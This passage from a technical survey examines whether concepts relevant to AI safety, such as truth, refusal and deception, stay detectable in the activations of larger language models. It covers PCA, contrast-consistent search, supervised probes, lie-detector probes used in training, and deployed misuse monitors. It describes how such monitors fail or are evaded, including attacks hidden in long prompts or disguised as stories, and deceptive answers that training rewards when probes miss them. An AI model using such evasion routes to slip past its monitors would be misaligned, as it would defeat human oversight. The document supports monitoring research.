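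Tests with a known answer also show that dictionaries detect real structure in models. Dictionaries trained on a chess model with random weights scored 0.11 on the board properties, compared with 0.48 for the trained model. When researchers edited a few dictionary entries to change GPT-2's behaviour, frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones.

The most important reply for measuring shares is from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found, according to Shi and colleagues' summary, that entries recurring across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable entries were mostly rare, but together they occupied subspaces that did recur. Different runs seem to divide the same rare information in different ways. The variance of a single rare entry is therefore close to arbitrary, but the variance of its subspace can still be a property of the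 model.

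## Unsupervised methods for finding concepts

Sparse autoencoders learn thousands of directions at once. Most other unsupervised methods look for a few directions that stand out, usually because the activations vary a lot along them. These methods can miss a concept that accounts for little of the variance, even when a probe trained on labels detects it almost perfectly.

### What PCA needs to find a direction

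With unlimited data, PCA would return the true directions of greatest variance. With limited data, some directions show extra spread by chance, and a real but weak direction can get lost among them. The simplest model of this problem has one real direction in otherwise even noise. Suppose the noise has variance v in each of d dimensions, and a concept adds variance b along one line. When d and N are large, the first principal component of N samples points partly along that line only if

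b / v > √(d/N)

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls b/v the signal-to-noise ratio. Statisticians call the threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Below it, according to *Sparse PCA* (2024), the first component lies almost at right angles to the true direction. If nothing is known about that direction in advance, no other method can estimate it better than chance in this model. In practice, *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out, the sample size and dimension are fixed, and the probability of losing the direction rises gradually.

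Above the threshold, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine between the first component and the true direction as

(1 − γ/r²) / (1 + γ/r)

where γ is d/N and r is b/v. The table applies this formula to a concept present in half the inputs, at a width of 4,096 and with 1,000 samples. For comparison, it includes a probe that uses the difference between the class means of 1,000 labelled samples.

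| b/v | Share of variance | Best possible probe | Difference of means, with labels | First component, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 92% | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 96% | 87% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The threshold is 2.02, so PCA misses the first concept entirely, while a classifier trained with labels still reaches 79% accuracy. For the strongest concept, labels make almost no difference. With 100,000 samples, the first principal component's accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best possible probe's in every row.

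For a small share s, the threshold is a sample size of about 1/(ds²). A concept with a 1% share at width 1,000 needs about 10 samples, and one with a 0.1% share at width 10,000 needs about 100. A probe was 99.9% accurate in both of these models in the theory section. If the share fell tenfold while the width stayed at 1,000, the requirement would rise a hundredfold, to about 1,000 samples. Unlabelled text is plentiful, so in even noise a falling share is not much of an obstacle to finding a common concept. A rare concept needs many more samples. If one input in a thousand has it and its separability is 40, PCA needs about 2.6 million samples at width 4,096.

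Noise in real activations varies by direction, and more data doesn't help a concept overtake directions that truly have more variance. Unless the concept has more variance than all of them, it appears further down the list of components, and if other components have similar variance, PCA may mix them with the concept. Fewer than 1/f components can each hold more than a fraction f of the variance, so a direction with 1% of the variance has fewer than 100 components above it, while one with 0.1% could have almost 1,000. Somebody then has to work out what each component means. Even in the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues, the top two components did not show a feature that the network had learned perfectly.

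### How contrast pairs raise the share

Researchers can remove much of the competing variance by choosing inputs in pairs. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" share a topic, a language and a format, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of the effect of these shared features. The result still includes the difference between a true statement and a false one.

In the earlier example, a balanced concept has class means 4 apart, and the activations have a total variance of 4,000. The concept contributes 4 of this, or 0.1%. Suppose that 99% of the remaining 3,996 is common to both members of a pair and that the other 1%, about 40, is independent in each. Subtracting one member's activations from the other's removes the common part and doubles the independent part to about 80. The concept adds +4 or −4 to the difference, depending on which member has it. If the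 sign is random, the concept contributes a variance of 16, and its share of the total rises to 16/(16 + 80), or about 17%.

The sign has to vary because PCA subtracts the average first. If the true statement always came first, the concept would add the same vector to every difference, and this subtraction would remove it. With yes-or-no questions, the sign varies even if nobody knows the answers, because "Yes" is correct for some questions and "No" for others.

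The share depends heavily on how well the pairs match:

| Other variance common to both members | Concept's share of the differences |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 67% |

How well the pairs are matched also determines how the concept's share of the differences changes as models grow. Suppose the total variance rises tenfold to 40,000, so the concept's raw share falls to 0.01%. If both members of each pair share all the new variance, the concept still accounts for 17% of the variance in the differences. If 1% of all the other variance still differs between members, the concept's share falls to 2%. A concept could therefore be much harder to find in a larger model's raw activations but no harder to find in the differences between paired activations.

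Using pairs helps less with rare concepts. If only a fraction p of the differences have a positive sign, the concept's variance in the differences is 4p(1−p) times its value when the signs are balanced. When p is 1%, the concept's share of the variance falls from 17% to 0.8%.

The drawback of using pairs is that a person has to decide how the members should differ. Researchers can use yes-or-no pairs to locate truth without an answer key, but they must already suspect that truth is worth looking for. Pairs would probably not reveal a concept that nobody had thought of.

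### Contrast-Consistent Search

The best-known method of this kind is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It turns each question into a "Yes" version and a "No" version and records an activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and likewise for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates them. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of

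[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages exclude one model because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. When a prompt full of wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS's accuracy stayed above 80%.

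Burns and colleagues also tried the top principal component of the pair differences, which doesn't use the consistency rule. It reached 70.1%, so most of the success seems to come from the pairs. They took this as evidence that truth often lies in a high-variance direction of the differences. Such a direction can still account for only a tiny share of the raw variance, as the arithmetic above shows.

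Neither method identifies which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possible labellings of each test set and kept the better one, which uses labels and rules out scores below 50%. Their models also had different architectures, so the results don't show how either method's scores change with model size within one family.

### The most prominent feature

CCS depends on truth being nearly the only property that consistently separates the pairs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can also reach zero loss by tracking any other yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Such a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the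 loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training will find it. Which property the probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts in a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at identifying a review's sentiment. PCA and a clustering method separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many CCS probes did so perfectly, and only their random starting weights determined which ones did. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods learned her opinion. A T5 model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

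Subtracting one member of a pair from the other may not cancel "Banana", even though both contain it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A model can represent combinations of features, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" may be one vector, A, in prompts with "Banana" and another, B, in prompts with "Shed". Subtracting the overall average leaves (A − B)/2 in one half of the data and its opposite in the other, which splits the pairs exactly by the irrelevant word. If the truth difference has length |D|, the word produces more variance than truth whenever |A − B| is more than twice |D|.

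Laurito and colleagues also show why CCS tends to choose the same directions as PCA. After centring, the variance of the differences along a direction is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where X and Y are the two members' positions along it. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which allows confident answers. The last term adds to the variance when the positions have opposite signs, which makes the answers consistent. In principle, a probe could make up for a low-variance direction with large weights, so the loss doesn't rule such directions out. Training probably reaches the high-variance ones more easily.

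The problem also appears with more realistic distractions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) used politicians' statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. In maths problems, saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two.

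Some of the methods that failed on the political statements, including prompting methods and a probe trained on labels from an easier task, don't rank directions by variance. So a feature's prominence to a model depends on more than its share of the variance. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example. Its method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, and the researchers tested it on pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. With a 70B Llama model, the method did no better than guessing, even though detecting the word "sun" is trivial with labels.

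Unsupervised methods do worse at finding rare concepts, as the arithmetic predicts, with one exception. Canavan and colleagues tested several of these methods at recognising malicious command sequences, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. On maths problems, CCS and PCA got much worse when every training solution was correct, but not when every solution was incorrect, even though centring should have removed truth in both cases. One possible reason is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others, which leaves some variance along the truth direction. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in text, also found that PCA got substantially worse on unbalanced data. PCA was already well behind probes and differences of means, which use labels.

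### Attempts to repair the methods

Laurito and colleagues remove the distracting features before looking for truth. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels the difference between true and false but keeps what they share. They then cluster the averages, and centre and rescale each cluster separately. If one cluster contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, the leftover (A − B)/2 disappears.

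On Mistral-7B with the random words, this raised the accuracy of the top component from 0.51 to 0.81 and that of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. The method also worked on five other models, but most of the six have about seven or eight billion parameters, so this isn't a test of scale. The method can only remove distractions that are prominent enough to form clusters. Laurito and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

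Another remedy is to use more components. Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of the first 128 or 256 principal components of the pair differences, weighting each component by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on an easier labelled task. Unlike the other methods, these ensembles did not favour political leaning over accuracy on the political statements, but they did not reliably solve the problem on other datasets. Rescaling the components to equal variance didn't help, so low variance was apparently not the only problem with the truth-related components.

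By the arithmetic above, better-matched pairs should also help, but they can narrow the concept. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) built pairs of programs that differed only by a single bug. On one benchmark, a direction from such pairs separated the two programs in each pair with high accuracy but did not carry over to choosing among model-written programs. The pairs had made one kind of error prominent rather than correctness in general.

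Ribeiro and colleagues also describe the trade-off between PCA and the difference of means. PCA keeps only the largest source of variation among the pair differences, so it misses correctness if length or formatting varies more. The difference of means needs labels and always includes correctness, but it mixes in everything else that tends to differ between correct and incorrect programs. All four of their models have seven or eight billion parameters.

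*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. It applies CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher and results were more consistent in larger models, so there is no sign that the concept becomes harder to find with scale. However, the models also differ in architecture and training, and the matched statements would hide a fall in the concept's raw share of variance.

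### Safety-relevant directions that come first

In some cases, a direction that matters for safety does explain the most variance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models each answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. For each model and role, they averaged the activations over all the answers in which the model took on the role. The first principal component of these averages ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the models' usual helpful assistant. The default assistant lay close to one end of this component and well inside the range of the other components.

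The position of a model's activations along a closely related direction predicted when the model would drift into harmful or bizarre behaviour during a conversation. Limiting activations along that direction reduced such behaviour.

The choice of data made this direction much more prominent. The model answered the same questions in every role, so most variation in subject matter cancelled out when the answers were averaged. Averaging 1,200 independent answers per role would also reduce the variance from differences between individual answers 1,200-fold. A list with fewer roles like ghost and bard might have produced a different first component. However, Lu and colleagues found a similar leading direction when they replaced the roles with 240 character traits. They still recommend calculating the axis as the default assistant's average minus the average of the roles, because the first component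 may represent something else in another model.

They also measured persona variation in 18,777 ordinary chat responses. The components of persona space together accounted for 19.4–33.6% of the activation variance. This figure covers a subspace with many dimensions and includes any variation in topic or style that falls inside it, so the assistant direction's own share could be much smaller.

| Model | Components needed for 70% of variance between roles | Minimum share of the first component |
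|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 3.7% |

The last column follows from the second, because the first component holds at least as much variance as any other. The pattern looks like dilution, but it could also reflect other differences between the models, which come from three families and vary in training and in the number of role averages. Separating the effect of scale from these differences would require comparing several sizes of one family.

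Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found another leading direction by comparing activations before and after training. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, then fitted a linear map from the original activations to the new ones. They subtracted the identity map, which leaves activations unchanged, and decomposed the result. The first component is the direction in which training changed the activations most, relative to their original size in that direction.

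In later layers, this component of the change in activations predicted refusal about as well as a probe trained on labels. Even the best component taken directly from the trained model's activations failed to predict it. Smaller components of the change responded to features such as fictional framing and role-play.

The researchers had again made the concept prominent through their choice of data. They trained the model on one behaviour, and harmful requests made up half the examples, so refusal was the obvious thing to find in the change. Ordinary training teaches many things at once. Pan and colleagues expect the number of important directions to increase with the complexity of the data and the size of the model. They also trained a 3B Llama model and an 8B Mistral model, but for these they reported only how well the training worked, so this expectation is untested.

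The method also needs the model from before training, and it mostly misses concepts the model already had. If a developer has both versions, a concept's small share of the activation variance does not in itself prevent the method from finding it, because the method ranks directions by how much training changed them rather than by how much the activations vary along them. However, the fitted map is less reliable along low-variance directions.

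### Ranking directions by their effect

A direction's variance doesn't measure how much the model uses it, so some methods instead rank directions by their effect on later layers or on the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this for a physics model that summarises each event in 256 numbers. For each of 8,000 events, the researchers calculated the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in the output for a small change in each direction. They averaged J′J over the events and ranked the eigenvectors of this average by eigenvalue, which is each direction's mean squared effect on the output. An eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is that direction's share of the total sensitivity. The researchers kept only directions that also appeared in a separate set of events.

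Suppose a concept has a standard deviation of 1 and moves the output by 10 per unit of change, while a background direction has a standard deviation of 20 and moves the output by only 0.1 per unit. The background has 400 times the variance, but the concept has 100 times the effect per unit and five times the effect per standard deviation, so it ranks first by either measure of effect.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) rescales every direction to unit variance, so it measures effects in standard deviations, and then ranks directions by their influence on the next layer. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) develops the theory behind such a basis, which leaves out directions that never vary or have no effect. Other researchers search directly for the change of fixed length at an early layer that most alters later activations.

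These rankings may resemble the variance ranking more than the example suggests. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that training makes a network sensitive to the directions in which its activations already vary. Each gradient step changes a layer's weights in proportion to the activations the layer receives, so the layer becomes sensitive to those directions. After training, a fairly small number of leading principal components accounted for a significant fraction of the network's sensitivity. Xu's experiments on language models show that the overlap isn't complete, since changes along the directions that the output matrix amplifies least had an outsized effect on predictions.

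When concepts are ranked by their effect on the output, a concept's share of the total sensitivity can also shrink if a larger model learns more features that influence its output, and the concept may then fall in the ranking. Averaging over inputs also hides concepts that rarely matter. If the concept "this is a test" changes a model's behaviour on one prompt in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, its average squared effect is a thousandth of its squared effect on that prompt. A concept that the model represents but never uses won't appear at all. It might still be worth monitoring, but it is less likely to be behind harmful behaviour.

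### Which methods a falling share would weaken

Of these methods, PCA on raw activations is the most vulnerable to a decline in a concept's share of variance. As with sparse autoencoders, the concept's rank by variance matters more than its share, so PCA can still find the concept with enough data unless the features that larger models add rank above it.

| Method | What has to be large | When a falling share would weaken it |
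|---|---|---|
| PCA on raw activations | Variance across the dataset | When new features outrank the concept or the sample is too small |
| CCS and PCA on pair differences | Variance within pairs | When the new variance differs between members of a pair |
| PCA on averages, as in *The Assistant Axis* | Variance between the averages | When the averages begin to differ in new ways |
| Comparing activations before and after training | Change caused by training | Not directly |
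| Ranking by effect | Influence on later layers or the output | Not directly |

In the middle three rows, the researcher has already narrowed the search by choosing pairs, roles or a training set. Falling shares would therefore hinder the search most when developers have the least idea what to look for. The main alternative then is ranking by effect, which needs neither labels nor a chosen contrast but finds only what the model uses on the inputs the researcher supplies.

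## Supervised monitoring when a concept holds little variance

A probe trained on labels can find a concept in a direction with little variance, because the labels show which differences between activations matter. But it has to estimate that direction from a limited number of examples, which gets harder as the concept's share of variance falls.

Suppose the scatter within the classes is even, half the examples have the concept, and the probe is the difference between the class means of n labelled examples. Each estimated mean is slightly wrong in every dimension, and these errors add noise to the probe's scores. If s is the concept's share of the variance and is small, the fraction of new inputs the probe classifies correctly is about

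Φ(½√separability / √(1 + 1/(ns)))

With unlimited labels, the probe's accuracy becomes Φ(½√separability), the accuracy of the best possible probe. To get close to that, it needs several times 1/s labels, where s is the concept's share of variance. That is a few hundred labels for a share of 1% and a few thousand for a share of 0.1%.

In the theory section, a share of 1% at width 1,000 and 0.1% at width 10,000 both allowed 99.9% accuracy. With 100 labels, a probe would reach 98.7% accuracy in the narrower model but 83% in the wider one, where it would need 1,000 labels to reach 98.7%. A falling share can therefore increase the number of labels needed to train a monitor, even if the concept remains just as decodable in principle.

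Contrast pairs reduce the number of examples needed. If the members of each pair share 99% of the unrelated variance, most of the error in the difference between the means cancels, and 50 pairs would give 99.9% accuracy in the wider model.

### Penalties on large weights

When the scatter is uneven, a good probe has to weight some directions more than others. Ridge regression does this by minimising the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write out the solution for each principal component separately. A component with variance v and covariance c with the label gets the weight

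c / (v + a)

where a is λ divided by the number of examples. Without the penalty the weight would be c/v, so the penalty multiplies it by v/(v + a). If a is 10, a component with a variance of 100 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with a variance of 1 keeps 9%.

The penalty harms the probe by shrinking some weights more than others. Shrinking them all equally would leave the ranking of inputs, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Suppose a balanced yes-or-no concept has a correlation of 0.9 with a component of variance 1 and 0.2 with a component of variance 100. If the scatter within each class is normal, an unpenalised probe is right 99% of the time. With the penalty a set to 10, the noisy second component dominates the score and accuracy falls to 75%.

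The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations, as with the untrained DINOv3 copy, so anyone comparing model sizes should choose λ separately for each model. This formula isn't exact for logistic regression, which most monitors use, but penalising large weights there also favours high-variance directions.

### Reducing the number of dimensions

Keeping only the top principal components before training can also reduce the number of labels a probe needs. If the concept in the wider model lay entirely within the top 100 of the 10,000 components, a probe restricted to those 100 would need only 100 labels to reach 99.9%. But if the concept lay entirely outside them, the probe would stay at chance no matter how many labels it had.

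A common rule is to keep enough components to cover 99% of the variance, which can completely discard a concept with a 0.1% share. Very large activations make the problem worse. Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 99.7% of the variance at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, so the rule would keep only one direction there.

Partial least squares (PLS) avoids this by choosing the directions that have the greatest covariance with the label. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied PLS to 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Its probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. In every model, AUROC peaked at two to eight PLS dimensions and then fell. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

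| Dimensions | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.718 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 0.758 | 0.951 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.943 |
| 32 | 0.621 | 0.939 |
| All, with a penalty on the weights | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The decline comes from the limited number of labels. After the first few directions, PLS increasingly fits chance correlations in the training examples that don't recur in new ones. With more labels, the peak should occur at a higher number of dimensions. The last row suggests that reducing the dimensions isn't essential, since a penalised probe on the whole activation did about as well or better. Part of the probe's advantage in GPT-2 could come from the choice of layer, though.

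A linear probe reads one direction, but PLS may need several steps to construct it, so the peak also doesn't show that correctness has between two and eight dimensions. In the two-component example above, a classifier using only the first PLS direction would be right 60% of the time, because the noisy component has the larger covariance with the label. Adding the second direction would restore accuracy to 99%.

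After Cho and colleagues reduced the dimensions, a simple classifier that assigned each answer to the nearer of the two class means was enough. In GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.60 with five labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. In Qwen2-7B, the classifier did about as well as logistic regression with up to 100 labels and slightly better with 400 (0.907 versus 0.894). Features chosen without labels reached only 0.51–0.62.

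### Directions that predict well but have no effect

A weak penalty lets a probe use low-variance directions, but the model itself may not use them. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues tested this by probing layer 8 of Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people. They would then copy the position along the probe's direction from one person's activation into another's, for example from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s. If the model used that direction for birth year, its predicted decade for the second person should have moved towards the 1980s.

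For comparison, they also trained a direction specifically to succeed at these swaps.

| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Error of predicted decade after the swap | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| Ridge probe with the best swap result | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 |
| Direction trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 |

The unpenalised probe predicted birth years most accurately on the examples it was trained on, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than leaving the activation unchanged. This is because, in a finite sample, even an unrelated component has a small covariance with the label by chance. The probe divides this covariance by the component's variance, so a component with tiny variance can get a large weight. With 8,000 examples and a label of unit variance, an unrelated component typically gets a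 weight of about 0.001 if its standard deviation is 10, and about 1 if its standard deviation is 0.01.

Testing on new people would have shown that this probe was unreliable, since its error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. Testing on new data missed the problem in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The unpenalised probe had a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, but steering the network with it had almost no effect.

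A strong penalty can make a probe miss a concept that lies in low-variance directions, while a weak one can let it rely on directions that the model ignores. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one whose direction has the most faithful effect under intervention, even if another predicts better. In both of their networks, an intermediate penalty worked best.

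This doesn't mean that models use only high-variance directions. In the Llama experiment, the top component alone had a variance of 25,570, so the successful ridge direction held less than 0.015% of the total. The swaps were also a weak test of low-variance directions, because copying a naturally occurring value along such a direction barely changes the activation. To check for a hidden effect, the researchers searched combinations of the 100 components that the unpenalised probe weighted most, and found none that changed the output.

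The recommendation is harder to follow for deception than for birth year, because there is no single correct output after an intervention that makes a model "more deceptive". The evidence also comes from one language model and from numerical labels, whereas most monitors classify. A monitor only has to predict, so it may still work even if changing the direction it reads doesn't affect the model's output. But if the model doesn't use the information in that direction, further training could remove it without changing the behaviour that the monitor is supposed to catch.

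### Checking whether the behaviour needs the direction

Steering tests whether adding a direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B with their correctness direction. Its error rate fell from 61% at the most negative setting to 52% at the most positive, while random directions changed it by less than one point. But strong enough steering can also change behaviour when the direction only overlaps with the one the model uses.

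A stricter check is to remove the direction by subtracting the activation's component along it at every token, then measure how often the behaviour still occurs. If a refusal direction is necessary for refusal, the model should refuse less often without it. The direction passes if the change has the expected sign and its confidence interval excludes zero.

Before the removal, the researcher uses a whitening step to check whether D, the difference between the class means, includes features that merely accompany the concept, such as formality or length. Such features often vary a lot within each class too, so the researcher finds the component with the most within-class variance, removes it and recalculates D. If the cosine between the old and new D is at least 0.8, the researcher uses the original for the test, and otherwise uses the new one. For example, if D has a length of 3 along that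 component and 4 at right angles to it, the cosine is exactly 0.8, so the original is kept.

In trials on refusal and sycophancy in a few open models, some directions worked well for detecting and steering the behaviour, but removing them did not reduce it. The 0.8 threshold comes from those trials, so it may not suit other concepts. When removing a direction does not reduce the behaviour, the result is also ambiguous, because later layers can sometimes rebuild what the researcher removed.

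Cho and colleagues ran a different removal test. They erased the correctness direction from five models' activations and then trained a new probe, which performed at chance. This shows that the erased direction contained the linearly readable information, but not whether the models' behaviour depended on it.

### Lie detectors in training, from 1B to 405B

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* is the largest test of a simple probe across model sizes, and it uses the probe during training. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, trained a logistic-regression probe on the middle layer of each model, at the last token of a response, then used it to decide who should judge pairs of truthful and deceptive answers.

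If the probe flagged an answer, a simulated expert judged it and preferred lies to the truth about 12% of the time. Otherwise, a simulated cheap labeller judged it and preferred lies about 73% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained the language model to score well on it.

Each probe's threshold was set to catch a fixed fraction of lies. At the strictest setting, 99%, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34% in the 1B Llama model to 14% in the 405B one. Qwen 3 models from 0.6B to 32B showed the same trend at the stricter settings. These rates can far exceed the 1% miss rate implied by the 99% threshold because training rewards the lies that the probe misses.

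These figures show that a linear probe at one layer can remain useful at 405 billion parameters. They depend on the behaviour of the reward model and the final model as well as the quality of the probe, so they don't measure decodability alone, and the researchers didn't measure variance share. The lies were unusually easy to identify because each one contradicted information in the prompt, and the researchers expect a monitor that only reads the text to outperform the probe on this dataset.

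The probe's training data affected the false alarm rate more than model size did. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest answers in Llama 70B and 1.9% in Qwen 32B. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7–14% in Llama and 43–67% in Qwen. The researchers advise developers to invest in representative training data for the detector before scaling up.

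### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies now run activation probes on real traffic, mostly to detect misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which uses a linear probe on all layers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, but the system would have refused only 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 escalated cases. This design lets a team set a low threshold for the probe without blocking many harmless users.

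Two of the choices made in training the probe are relevant to weak signals. The probe used every layer, which worked better than using fewer, and it averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one stray token couldn't trigger an alarm. Training on more than about a quarter of the data didn't improve it.

Averaging over too many tokens has the opposite problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes Google deployed. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A 500-token request makes up only 1/1,800 of the average over a 900,000-token prompt. A non-linear probe that took the highest score over windows of ten tokens missed only 3% of these attacks, but it missed 42% of attacks that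 another model had disguised as stories.

At the largest scale, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent network as a probe on the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The probe kept improving with more training data, up to about a million passages labelled by other language models. Because the probe is non-linear and retains information from earlier tokens, its success doesn't show that misuse is linearly decodable.

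False-alarm rates depend heavily on the material:

| Monitor | Material | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe alone | All production traffic | 5.5% |
| Same, with the second stage | All production traffic | 0.05% |
| Kramár and colleagues, ten-token windows | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% |
| Same | Harmless security questions | 6.7% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Difficult harmless sessions | 5.4% |
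| Same | Harmless coding sessions | 0.56% |

Even with a low false-positive rate, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, only about one alert in 54 is real. AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful sessions are, so a high AUROC doesn't rule this out.

OpenAI uses similar classifiers. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, and the company acknowledges that its safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. OpenAI also monitors its models internally. SecurityWeek reports that staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false.

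### What to record for each new model

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that activation monitors, such as probes, are tied to one checkpoint's representations, so even a routine update can invalidate them. When Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2 probe to GPT-2 Medium, its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium. Teams therefore have to retrain or at least retest their probes when the model changes, and could record four quantities as they do so.

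| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Variance share | p(1−p)\|D\|²/tr(S) at every layer, using the same texts for every model and leaving out tokens with very large activations |
| Position in the spectrum | Number of top principal components a probe needs to come within 0.01 AUROC of a probe on the full activation |
| Labels needed | Smallest training set that comes within 0.01 AUROC of the full one, averaged over several random samples |
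| Transfer | AUROC and false-alarm rate on kinds of data left out of training, with the threshold unchanged |

Together, these measurements would help a team work out why a monitor got worse. If the share halves and the number of labels needed roughly doubles, dilution is a likely cause, and more labels or better-matched pairs should help. If the share is steady but a probe needs many more components, the concept has probably moved into lower-variance directions, and the team should check the probe's penalty and any dimensionality reduction. If only transfer gets worse, the team should fix the training data first.
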